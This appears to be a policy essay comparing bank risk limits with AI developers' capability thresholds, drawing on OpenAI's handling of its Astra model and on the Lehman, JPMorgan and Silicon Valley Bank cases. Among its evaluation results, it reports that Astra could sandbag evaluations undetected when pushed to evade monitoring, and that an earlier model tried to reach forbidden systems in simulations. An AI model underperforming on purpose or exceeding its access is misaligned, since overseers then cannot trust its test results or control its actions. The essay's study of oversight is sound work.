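The traders at the hypothetical bank breach their limit when their measured stress loss exceeds $1bn, and they can end the breach by selling. They can also breach the limit without trading, because prices move. The Financial Stability Board wants limits to be measurable partly so that a bank does not unknowingly exceed its risk capacity when markets change.

A capability threshold is a *trigger*, a condition that creates new duties, such as OpenAI's duty to have safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability. Companies want their models to become more capable, so they expect to reach these triggers and plan for them. A company comes closest to breaching a risk limit if it then trains, uses or releases the model without the required safeguards.

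| | Trading limit | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What staff assess | Stress loss in dollars | Test results and expert findings |
| What follows when the figure or ability passes the line | A breach | A duty to have stronger safeguards |
| What counts as a breach | Loss above $1bn | Work on or release of the model without those safeguards |
| How to end the breach | Sell positions | Add the safeguards or stop |

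A model can also cross a threshold without further training, because users find better tools and techniques for using it. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. A model released as High in March could turn out to be Critical in June. The company would then be running a Critical model with safeguards designed for a High one, and might not know it.

### Whether Astra was a breach

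OpenAI's handling of Astra, its first Critical model, shows how hard it can be to identify a breach. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard for safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the rest. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing met the new requirements, but a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

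If a breach depends on the rating, there was none, because OpenAI already considered the safeguards good enough by the time it rated the model Critical. If it depends on the model's actual ability, the answer is less clear, because Astra had its skills before 1 September. If it was already Critical on 7 August, OpenAI could continue working on it only if it had specified its Critical standard by then. The framework lists security practices for High models but leaves those for Critical models to be specified later. OpenAI could argue that the isolation, encryption and monitoring it announced in August served as the Critical standard, but it did not present them as a general standard that outsiders could check.

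OpenAI also has a reasonable defence under the framework. Models "forecasted to reach" Critical need additional safeguards during development, which is a weaker requirement than halting, and a model that might be Critical arguably belongs in that group. A bank would find this argument harder to make. If its staff could not tell whether the traders were over $1bn, a supervisor would probably want the traders to stop adding risk until the staff could tell.

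In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still working on the revision when it rated Astra. Because OpenAI had not promised this, the delay was not a breach, but the delay left more of the decision to judgement. Under the framework, test results inform a rating that also reflects "holistic judgment", and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The board may reverse that decision.

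Almost a year before Astra, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI did stop work in August, at what it called great cost, so the framework had some effect in practice. But OpenAI's choice to stop does not show that its rules would have forced it to.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

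Koessler and colleagues distinguish a capability threshold from a *risk threshold*, which caps the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold is closer to a bank's risk limit. Capability is easier to test, but it is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself. If twice as many criminals start using a model, the risk may double while its test scores stay the same.

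Nuclear regulators use risk thresholds directly. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that operators in the United States must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year. If 100 reactors were at exactly that level, there would be about one such accident a century. The paper finds AI companies' practice much vaguer, with a loosely defined condition that may lead to a loosely defined response.

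Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps how a model could cause harm, and finally identifies the abilities at which the risk would become too high. In 2024 they thought that companies mostly considered whether a harm was possible and paid too little attention to how likely it was. Paying too little attention to likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, since a model may have a dangerous ability that few criminals can access.

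*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios, because modeling every possible one is extremely difficult. Other industries disagree on what level of risk is acceptable, so an AI company has no agreed figure to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

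### From a tolerated risk to a test score

Suppose an AI developer's directors accept a 1% chance per year that its models cause or enable a cyberattack costing at least $500m. The risk staff identify three pathways to such an attack, and the directors give each pathway a share of the 1%.

| Pathway | Tolerated chance per year |
|---|---|
| Criminals misuse the model through the company's service | 0.5% |
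| Thieves steal the weights and run the model without safeguards | 0.3% |
| The model attacks outside systems during training or testing | 0.2% |
| Total | 1% |

For the first pathway, the staff estimate that four capable criminal groups will try to misuse the model each year and that one in ten will get past the safeguards, an average of 0.4 groups a year (4 × 10%). To keep the risk at or below 0.5%, the model can add no more than 1.25 percentage points to each of those groups' chances of carrying out the attack (0.5% ÷ 0.4).

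No test can directly measure whether a model would raise criminals' success rate by 1.25 percentage points, so the company tests the model on a set of hacking tasks and asks experts how much a model with a given score would help criminals.

| Score on the hacking test | Added chance of success per group | Yearly risk from this pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 points | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1 point | 0.4% |
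| 60% | 2 points | 0.8% |
| 70% | 4 points | 1.6% |

The experts' estimate doubles with every ten points on the test, so it reaches 1.25 at a score of about 53%, which becomes the trigger. The company can still sell a model that scores 60% if it improves its safeguards until only 6.25% of groups get past them, because 4 × 6.25% × 2% is again 0.5%.

The test score is the only number here that staff can measure directly. The 1% and the way it is divided are choices about how much danger to impose on other people. The four groups and the experts' table are estimates. The one-in-ten figure may be based partly on tests of the safeguards, but hired testers can be more or less skilled than real criminals.

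Modest errors in these estimates would change the trigger a lot. It should be 43% if eight groups try instead of four, and can be 63% if only two do. If the number of groups, the share that gets through and the added chance of success are all double the estimates, the trigger should be about 23%, assuming the experts' pattern continues at lower scores. An executive who wants a 63% trigger could justify it just by arguing that only two groups will try, which would be hard to disprove.

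Koessler and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest giving different parts of an estimate to different assessors. Someone who estimates only the number of criminal groups may not know which answer would let the company launch its model. The board could also approve the main estimates along with the trigger, so the executive would have to defend her estimate of two groups to the directors.

The added risk also depends on whether the baseline includes rivals' models. If it does, and a rival already sells a similar model, this one may add almost nothing to the criminals' chances, and the calculation would permit a much higher score. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to measure added risk where the danger existed before AI, but they warn that companies could all behave recklessly if each expected the others to. OpenAI's clause about rivals offers some protection against this, since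 the company may relax its safeguards only if it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. The Financial Stability Board is more sceptical of such comparisons and tells banks not to base their limits strictly on those of their peers.

Directors also have to decide whether managers may move risk between pathways. American regulators used to limit the risks of a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, but replaced these limits with a combined one of 100 in a million. The total allowed barely changed, but a launch with risks of 60, 20 and 10 in a million would have failed the old test and passes the new one. A combined limit would similarly let the developer's managers use most of the 1% on criminal misuse.

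### What a developer has instead of capital

The hypothetical bank can bear losses of $10bn because it has enough capital. An AI developer might be able to cover $500m in damage from an attack with its cash or insurance, but insurance is uncertain. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage.

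Even full insurance would only compensate people after the harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes thousands of deaths, which no amount of capital can absorb. The ability to limit the damage lies mostly with organizations outside the company, such as hospitals that can work without their computers or software makers that repair flaws quickly. A board can't calculate this ability from the company's accounts, and raising more money would not increase it.

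The bank definition of capacity applies better to AI where it includes computer systems and expertise. In August 2026 OpenAI had more work planned than it could run in sufficiently secure environments, so it left some on hold. It estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it was false. A board could ask how much work the company can isolate and monitor to this standard, and forbid managers to exceed that amount. Staff could measure this capacity, although it would be a capacity to prevent harm rather than absorb it.

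### Adding up risks and checking the estimates

Probabilities of the same harm are in one way easier to add than bank limits, because their sum is an upper bound even if the pathways to that harm are connected. The chance that at least one of the developer's three pathways leads to a $500m attack is therefore at most 1%, the sum of their separate chances. The directors could still misjudge the size of the damage from this sum, because a single weakness in the company's network might let thieves take the weights and let the model reach outside systems in the same week.

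Different harms are harder to combine. The directors cannot compare a 1% chance of a $500m loss with a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths unless they decide how to value a life. Koessler and colleagues think that common units would help companies spend their safety budgets consistently. Without common units, the threshold for biology might allow far more risk than the one for cybersecurity without anyone noticing.

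Banks can also check many of their estimates against experience, because some borrowers default every year. They have fewer severe recessions to learn from, so their estimates of stress losses also rely on judgement, but an AI developer has much less experience to draw on. If ten developers each run a true 1% risk of a $500m attack every year, and the risks are independent, the chance of a decade without such an attack is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the true risk is 2%, the chance is still 13%. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the directors had kept the risk within their 1% limit.

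Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which are more common than large-scale harm. They also point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about the number and intentions of attackers. Governments may therefore be better able to estimate the number of criminal groups than the staff who put it at four.

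OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in laboratory tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These results suggest a real improvement, but they do not give a yearly probability of harm, which also depends on how often such situations arise outside the laboratory.

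The model being tested can also distort the result. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A dishonest trader can hide losses from a bank, but a loan cannot distort its own stress test. So far the evidence is mostly about models instructed to behave this way, but it is a good reason not to base a board's limit on a single score.

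### Why banks need no separate appetite for AI

The OCC's November 2026 framework does not ask banks for a separate risk appetite for AI, and it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, according to National Law Review. This makes sense for companies that use AI. If an AI agent sends a bank's money to the wrong account, the bank has an operational loss, and if a chatbot misstates a fee, the bank may have broken consumer law. The bank already has appetites for operational and compliance risk, which apply whether a person or a computer made the mistake. The OCC also observes that a simple agent with authority to start transactions may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. A bank can reduce that danger by restricting what the agent may do.

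A developer sells the same ability to many customers and has less control over what they connect it to. Much of the harm from misuse would fall on third parties and might never appear as a loss in the developer's accounts. An existing risk appetite that covers the developer's own operational losses would therefore miss most of the risk, so the OCC's reason for not requiring a separate appetite does not apply to the developer.

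The developer also cannot simply borrow a method of measurement from bank regulators. American Banker notes that when the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI because it was "novel and rapidly evolving".

### Limits on risks that banks cannot count

Banks also set an appetite for risks they cannot express as a probability. The Financial Stability Board asks them to set "some form of boundaries or indicators" for the risks they describe in words, so that they can monitor those risks. A qualitative assessment can serve as the measurement when a risk cannot be quantified.

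A bank cannot count the money laundering it has failed to notice, but its board can cap the number of customers whose identity checks are overdue, and staff can report that number every month. A capability threshold could be a similar indicator of danger, so the lack of a reliable probability of harm does not by itself rule out the bank model.

The reply has limits, because these are also the risks that banks find hardest to control. Australia's securities regulator found in 2019 that some large companies had operated outside their boards' appetites for non-financial risk for months or years. After their April 2026 rule on reputation risk, American regulators reissued fifteen guidance documents in June without references to reputation risk, according to the OCC (2026).

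The Financial Stability Board also says that limits should not be ambiguous or subjective. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests testing a threshold by whether several evaluators with the same resources would agree that a model had crossed it. OpenAI's definition of Critical could fail this test because it covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems. One evaluator might accept three systems as many, while another might want thirty. Directors could ask staff to name the systems and the number before testing begins.

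An AI developer could instead set the limit on missing safeguards rather than on capability. Its risk appetite statement would forbid it to train, internally use or release a model past a capability threshold unless the required safeguards were in place. Staff would have to treat a model as past the threshold once they could no longer rule out that it was.

Under such a rule, when OpenAI's staff could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in early August, they would have listed every piece of Astra work still running and checked it against the Critical standard. Any work that did not meet the standard would have been a breach that someone had to report and correct, much like the traders' $0.3bn. The rule would work only if the company wrote down the required safeguards before it had a model that needed them.

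## Whether board-approved limits have restrained bank managers

Bank executives have often gotten around their own risk limits. At Lehman Brothers they raised the limit, at JPMorgan Chase they tolerated breaches and adopted a model that gave lower estimates of risk, and at Silicon Valley Bank they changed an assumption about depositors. Statistical studies are more encouraging, finding that banks with stronger risk officers did better in the 2008 crisis, but they provide little evidence on whether board approval was the reason.

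None of these banks was bound by the OCC's heightened standards at the time, so their cases aren't evidence that the standards fail. Lehman collapsed in 2008 and JPMorgan took its losses in 2012, before the OCC issued the standards. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, but it was a state bank and the standards apply to national banks. The three cases are still useful because they show what executives tried when a limit became inconvenient and how much their directors knew about it.

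### Raising the limit at Lehman Brothers

Lehman, an American investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008. A court-appointed examiner interviewed more than 250 people and reported in 2010. He traced part of the collapse to a change of strategy in 2006, when Lehman began to keep risky property investments and loans that it would previously have sold on. Its net assets grew by 48% in little more than a year, to $397bn, and much of the growth was in assets that it could not easily sell in a downturn.

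Lehman had a firm-wide limit much like the invented bank's $6bn. It was the most the firm could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. Staff compared measured risk with the limit every day, and executives described it to the board, regulators and credit rating agencies as a meaningful control.

If Lehman exceeded the limit, a committee of senior executives, including the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer, decided what to do. One witness thought the committee had to reduce the risk immediately, but most witnesses said senior managers could also grant a temporary exemption or raise the limit. Executives presented the limit to the directors, but the examiner could not establish whether they were asking for approval or only informing them.

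The executives raised the limit three times in little more than a year.

| Date of increase | Old limit | New limit | What the examiner found |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2006 | $2.3bn | $3.3bn | The old method of calculation would have given a limit several hundred million dollars lower |
| 7 September 2007 | $3.3bn | $3.5bn | The chief risk officer thought that the executives had not yet settled the question |
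| 14 January 2008, backdated to 3 December 2007 | $3.5bn | $4bn | The previous year's assumptions would have given about $2.5bn |

Before the first increase, Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, argued for a limit of $2.6bn or $2.7bn. Other senior managers wanted more, and $3.3bn was apparently a compromise. The directors learned of the new limit in January 2007 and agreed that Lehman had to take more risk to compete. They all later told the examiner they had supported the growth strategy.

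A formal vote would therefore probably have favored the executives. But the OCC's later rule on disagreements would have required Antoncic to tell the directors about a material dispute with the chief executive. They could then have asked why their risk officer wanted a limit at least $600m lower.

Lehman raised the limit a second time four days before a board meeting. Antoncic wrote that the executives needed to look at the increase again because the firm expected revenue to slow, which would reduce how much risk it could take. In October another risk manager conceded to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised Lehman, that the firm probably should not have raised the limit when it did.

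The executives calculated the third increase in the limit from a revenue forecast of $21bn for 2008, 9% more than Lehman earned in 2007. Outside analysts expected about $19.2bn. The executives backdated the new limit to 3 December, which removed every breach of the firm-wide limit after that date from the record. They recommended the $4bn limit to the board on 29 January, two weeks after they adopted it.

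They warned the directors that the revenue forecast was "very aggressive", but most of the directors the examiner asked did not know about the changes to the calculation or could not remember discussing them. Two said they would have wanted to know. The formula also had an obvious weakness, because managers who were optimistic about profits automatically gave themselves more room for risk.

The examiner later told a congressional hearing that Lehman kept exceeding its limits and responded by raising them, according to Courthouse News. Executives at an AI company would be doing the same if they rewrote a capability threshold so that only a more dangerous model would cross it.

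If a rule had required the board's consent in advance in September 2007 and January 2008, the executives could not have raised the limit first and explained it later, or erased six weeks of breaches by themselves. The directors might still have agreed, but they would have made the decision themselves, in the middle of a credit crisis, rather than hearing about it afterward.

### What Lehman's directors knew

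In late May 2007 Lehman committed to help buy Archstone, a large owner of apartment buildings. The riskiest part of its commitment was a $2.3bn investment that it hoped to resell. Lehman usually added new commitments to its measured risk immediately, but it left this one out until 13 August. The risk staff said they had been looking for a stable way to calculate its risk. If they had counted it from the start, Lehman would have been over its risk limit for much of the summer.

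Their difficulty may have been genuine, but they could have entered a cautious estimate until they had a better one. By leaving the investment out, Lehman treated a large, uncertain risk as if it were zero.

On 11 September Lehman's executives told the board that risk remained within the limits. This was true of the average for August, but by then the bank was $97m over the limit it had raised four days earlier. The directors did not learn of any breach of the firm-wide limit until 15 October. If staff had counted Archstone promptly, the breaches would have begun about four and a half months before that date.

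Even then, Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer, gave the board a milder figure. He said that measured risk had averaged $3.7bn in the previous month, $200m over the limit, but on the day of the meeting it was $4.27bn, or 22% over. The board's chart usually showed measured risk next to the limit, but O'Meara had the limit removed from the chart. He told the examiner that management was not troubled by the breach and that he preferred to explain it in person.

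He also told the directors that Lehman had the *capacity* to take at least $4bn of risk. He was treating the margin between appetite and capacity as if it were available for use. Lehman's measured risk that day was more than $4bn.

Many directors said later that they would have liked to know how large the breaches were and how long they had lasted, and to discuss the reasons with management. None said the information would have changed their views. This is the most discouraging evidence for anyone who wants to rely on directors, though people who supported a failed strategy may not be the best judges of what they would have done with better information.

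The examiner found no good legal claim against the directors or executives over any of this. The limits were internal guidance that executives could legally exceed.

Lehman also faced weaker outside rules than a large national bank does today. Courthouse News reports that Mary Schapiro, a later SEC chairman, called the SEC supervision programme Lehman belonged to "flawed in its design". SEC rules required an independent risk function, but in 2006 and 2007 Lehman's risk staff reported to the head of a business line.

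In September 2007 Lehman announced that O'Meara would replace Antoncic as chief risk officer. The examiner found no evidence that the breaches were the reason. Under the OCC's later rule on removals, someone would at least have had to explain to the directors why Antoncic was being replaced.

### Tolerating breaches

Executives can exceed a limit without raising it if nobody enforces it. In October 2007 Lehman's risk committee temporarily approved the breach of the firm-wide limit because of "unusual circumstances in the marketplace". The circumstances were unusual, but risk limits are needed mainly at such times.

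Lehman was also slow to stop lending after its executives were warned of the risk. Roger Nagioff took over its bond and loan division in May 2007 and quickly concluded that it was lending far too much for company takeovers. He showed the chief executive, Richard Fuld, that these loans could lose $3.2bn in a crisis. Fuld was surprised and concerned, and the executives authorised Nagioff to cut the commitments from $36bn to $20bn by the end of the year. In the two months after Nagioff first spoke to Fuld, Lehman took on another $25.4bn of commitments.

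Nagioff explained that bankers were already negotiating many deals and that Lehman did not believe it could drop them abruptly. The directors did not learn that measured risk in this business was almost double its limit. Under the OCC's later standards, they should at least have received quarterly reports comparing the bank's risk with its appetite, although a breach by one business might have appeared only as a detail.

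JPMorgan's breaches were more numerous. Its Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, and in 2012 its traders in London lost at least $6.2bn on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In March 2013, a US Senate subcommittee reported more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012.

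The bank's systems detected these breaches. Common Dreams (2013) quotes the subcommittee's finding that staff routinely reported them to managers, risk personnel and traders. But the breaches prompted neither an in-depth review nor immediate action to reduce the risk. The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses*, which covers the same investigation, reports that the bank "routinely disregarded" breaches as its traders enlarged their position.

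The directors do not appear on the subcommittee's list of people who regularly received the reports. Leaving them out would not necessarily have broken a rule, because in 2012 the OCC, which supervised JPMorgan's national bank, had only informal expectations about risk governance, and the FSB had not yet published its Principles. A written procedure that graded breaches by severity, as the OCC now expects, should have sent at least some of the 330 breaches to the board.

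The number of breaches can overstate the problem, because a busy trading desk has many limits, some of them only warnings, and one position can breach several at once or the same one every day. A few dozen breaches might reflect badly chosen limits. But if traders breach their limits hundreds of times in four months and nobody makes them cut their positions, either the limits are wrong or the managers are wrong not to enforce them.

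The clearest evidence about directors comes from a review published in October 2019 by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets. ASIC examined how boards at seven large listed financial companies oversaw non-financial risks, such as breaking the law or mistreating customers, and concentrated on compliance risk.

ASIC found that managers had operated outside their boards' risk appetites for months or years. It also found that important information was buried in long board papers and that measures of compliance risk gave directors an incomplete picture. It told boards to hold managers to the stated appetite more actively.

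APRA already required most of these companies to have a board-approved risk appetite statement. The directors had approved the appetites and could have demanded that managers return within them, but too often they let managers keep exceeding them.

There may have been reasonable explanations. A bank can sell a bond in minutes, but it may need two years to replace a computer system that overcharges customers. To get immediate compliance, a board would have to close the business, which might harm the customers more. It could instead set a date for returning within the appetite, require monthly reports, and reduce executives' pay if they missed the date.

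The comparison with AI is close here because dangerous model capabilities resemble compliance risk more than they do a trading loss. An AI company would be tolerating a breach if it kept training or selling a model past a capability threshold without the safeguards the threshold required.

### Changing the measurement

Executives can also end a breach by changing how the bank measures risk, so that the estimate falls below the limit. The Chief Investment Office did this with its *value at risk*, an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio is expected to stay within on, for example, 95 of every 100 trading days.

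In January 2012 the traders' positions pushed the whole bank above its value-at-risk limit of $125m. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140m. At the end of the month a new model halved the office's measured value at risk, from $132m to $66m. This ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced their positions.

The change of model raises suspicion because staff in the office that would benefit had developed the new one, and they introduced it while the bank was over its limit. The office argued that the old model overstated the risk, and the bank's model reviewers approved the replacement. The Hill reports that traders who ran into trouble with a risk model pushed for a new one rather than changing their trades. JPMorgan returned to the old model that May, after the losses had become public.

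The traders also began valuing their holdings more generously. According to The Hill, a bank spreadsheet from March 2012 showed year-to-date losses of $161m under the new valuation methods and $593m under the old ones. On 10 April the office reported an estimated daily loss of $6m, then changed it to $400m an hour and a half later. Any limit based on reported losses would have depended on which figures the traders chose to report.

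Managers at Silicon Valley Bank changed one assumption. The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40bn in a day, and the bank failed.

The bank had a limit on how far a change in interest rates could reduce its *economic value of equity*, the estimated value of everything it owned minus everything it owed. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes a report from late 2021 that already recorded that the bank was breaching its own limits on this measure. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had exceeded its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017.

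In April 2022 the managers assumed that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. To see why this helped, imagine a small bank with $10bn of bonds, $9bn of deposits and $1bn of equity. For each percentage point that interest rates rise, a bond or deposit loses roughly 1% of its value per year of *duration*, a measure of how long the money is tied up. The bonds have a duration of four years, and the bank's limit is that it may lose at most 30% of its equity if rates rise two points.

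| | Deposits stay two years | Deposits stay three years |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of the bonds | $0.8bn | $0.8bn |
| Fall in the value of the deposits, which the bank owes | $0.36bn | $0.54bn |
| Loss of equity | $0.44bn | $0.26bn |
| Share of the $1bn of equity | 44% | 26% |
| Within the 30% limit? | No | Yes |

A fall in the value of the deposits helps the bank, because it can keep using cheap money while other banks pay more. If depositors stay for three years, the bank is safer than it thought. But if they leave after a week, the benefit disappears and the bank still owns the bonds. The bank's assets and liabilities are the same in both columns.

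The bank's new assumption about how long deposits would stay reduced its measured risk without reducing its actual risk. The Federal Reserve considered the assumption poorly supported, because many of the deposits were too recent to provide much history and rising rates tend to make depositors move their money sooner.

The directors could have questioned this, but the review concluded that management had not given them adequate information about the bank's risks. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. In the letter introducing the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the executives for mismanaging basic risks, the directors for failing to hold them accountable, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

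The relevant rules made the board responsible for overseeing risk, and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on effective boards in 2021. Even the OCC's stricter standards would not clearly have required a board vote on the new assumption, since they do not require one for each risk model. The best protection would have been a risk officer with the standing to object, but the bank had none at the time.

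AI researchers could keep a model's score below a capability threshold by choosing a different test or by giving the model less help with each task.

### Leaving the largest risks out of the test

Lehman changed its measurements less deliberately. Every month it ran *stress tests*, which estimated how much it would lose in events such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. When it introduced the tests in about 2005, it applied them only to assets it could easily trade. It owned little else at the time, so the omission hardly mattered.

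Lehman then changed its strategy without updating its stress tests. It bought more commercial property and private companies, which the tests did not cover. Until late 2007 the tests also omitted, apparently by accident, loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made. Risk staff discussed adding the missing investments in 2006 and 2007 but took no significant steps until 2008, when two experimental tests showed what the regular ones had missed.

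| | Loss on investments already in the tests | Loss on investments previously left out | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experimental test | $2bn | $7.4bn | $9.4bn |
| Another experimental test | $2.5bn | $10.9bn | $13.4bn |

In both tests, about four-fifths of the loss came from investments that Lehman had been leaving out. The staff never showed these results to senior management. In January 2008 executives had told the board's finance and risk committee that the worst-case loss was $3.2bn. They did not mention a newer "credit crunch" scenario with a loss of $3.99bn, although early drafts of the presentation had included it.

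The committee's papers for that meeting did state that the tests excluded property and private companies. None of the directors the examiner asked remembered noticing this. Some thought the exclusion reasonable, and one said he would have wanted to know about it if it was material. Mentioning a gap somewhere in a long document is not much use if nobody tells the readers how much it matters.

After March 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ran its own tests on Lehman, using two scenarios based on the near-collapse of Bear Stearns, another investment bank. Lehman failed both, and the New York Fed then drew up a new set of assumptions, according to a passage quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010). New assumptions can be a sensible way to check a result, but someone also has to decide what the firm must do about a failure.

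An AI company could also have this problem without acting in bad faith. It might design its tests for a model that answers questions, then sell a model that can operate a computer for days without supervision. If nobody updates the tests, the directors will keep getting reassuring scores for the part of the business that matters least. An annual review should therefore cover what the tests leave out, as well as whether the model passed them.

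### A limit that worked until executives dropped it

Investigators write long reports about banks that lose billions, but they have little reason to write about a trader who wanted a bigger position and gave up because of the limit. If limits restrained managers at 95 banks out of 100, a reader of official inquiries might learn only about the other five, where the limits failed.

Lehman's own records provide rare evidence of a limit restraining a bank's managers. Its *single transaction limit*, which Lehman had agreed with the rating agencies to adopt, capped the amount that the firm could lend, or was likely to lose, on any one loan for a takeover. The cap depended partly on Lehman's equity, which was smaller than that of its main rivals, so the firm had to decline some large deals or take a smaller share in them.

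In late 2006 the executives stopped enforcing the limit because it had lost them too many deals. Antoncic and the head of the credit business wanted to keep it, but more senior executives overruled them. The examiner found no evidence that the executives told the directors. Over the following months the firm made large loans that the limit would have prevented, and some executives soon worried about how to fund them. One of these executives wrote to O'Meara in July 2007 that "this is why one has concentration limits".

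Lehman's executives had a motive to remove the limit because it had restrained the bankers. This is probably the best evidence from Lehman for a board vote. The executives had promised outsiders that they would waive the limit only in rare circumstances, but they could still abandon it without asking the board. If the rule had required the directors' consent, the executives would have had to explain why a limit that was working as intended should be removed.

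In July 2007, staff proposed bringing the limit back in a weaker form. They had previously used a maximum loss of $250m to $350m per loan. They now suggested raising it to $400m and calculating the loss in a new way that halved every figure. Thirty of the loans Lehman had agreed to in the previous year exceeded the old upper figure of $350m, but only nine would have exceeded the proposed limit.

For example, one loan to Harman, an audio equipment company, had a calculated loss of $692m, far over the old limit of $350m. The proposed method cut the calculated loss to $346m, which would have been comfortably within the new limit of $400m. The staff argued that the old method included a type of risk that this limit did not need to cover. But a director who saw only the increase in the limit would have thought it modest, although the two changes together would have allowed loans more than twice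 as risky as before.

By testing old cases under the new rules, the directors could have estimated how much they were giving up. Auditors could likewise test an AI company's past models under new rules.

### What statistical studies can add

Researchers can avoid some of the bias towards disasters by comparing many banks. In "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk" (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. It took account of whether the company had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

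They then measured *tail risk*, the danger of unusually large losses, as the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days).

Companies that scored higher on the index one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits relative to their assets the next. Those with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. The researchers compared each company with itself over time as well as with others, so permanent differences between cautious and reckless companies cannot easily explain the result.

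A temporary difference between banks could explain a correlation between a strong risk function and low risk. For example, a new chief executive who wants a safer bank might sell risky loans and also promote the risk officer. The officer's rank and the bank's safety would improve together, even if the officer did nothing. Statistical methods can reduce this problem, but the correlation alone cannot show which caused the other.

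Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had poor share returns during the financial crisis, but better returns than banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive. This fits the record at Lehman and JPMorgan, where staff often measured the risk but the information did not reach the directors.

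Walter Gontarek and Yacine Belghitar (2018) examined risk appetite more directly in a study of risk governance at American bank holding companies. They reported that adopting risk appetite practices was associated with better performance and lower tail risk. The finding is encouraging for the bank model, but banks that adopted the practices may have differed in other ways, and a bank can adopt several practices at once. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the directors' vote from that of better limits, better data or a more determined supervisor.

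These studies support having an independent risk officer more strongly than the board's vote. They also measure what happened to banks and their shareholders, whereas the main concern with AI is harm to everyone else. This difference matters because researchers have found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis.

The OCC's size threshold could provide a better test. Researchers could compare national banks just above the $50bn threshold with similar banks just below it. If the OCC raises the threshold as it has proposed, 30 banks would leave the heightened standards at once. Some would presumably keep the annual board vote and others would drop it. Researchers could then compare how often each group raised its limits, how long breaches lasted and how often staff changed their models. Banks that kept the vote might be more careful anyway, so the comparison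 would be imperfect, but it would examine the clause that an AI company would be copying.

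## Whether AI companies' directors are placed to refuse management

Directors at Anthropic and OpenAI have the formal power to refuse their executives, and a committee of OpenAI's directors has twice formally asked for models to be delayed. But they have less of the help that bank rules give directors, such as a risk officer whose job and pay the board controls. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, founders hold most of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors who refuse them.

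### How Anthropic's Trust chooses directors

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. Anthropic gave much of that power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time.

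According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of its board when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined. His arrival brought the board to seven directors, two of whom, Dario and Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic and run it.

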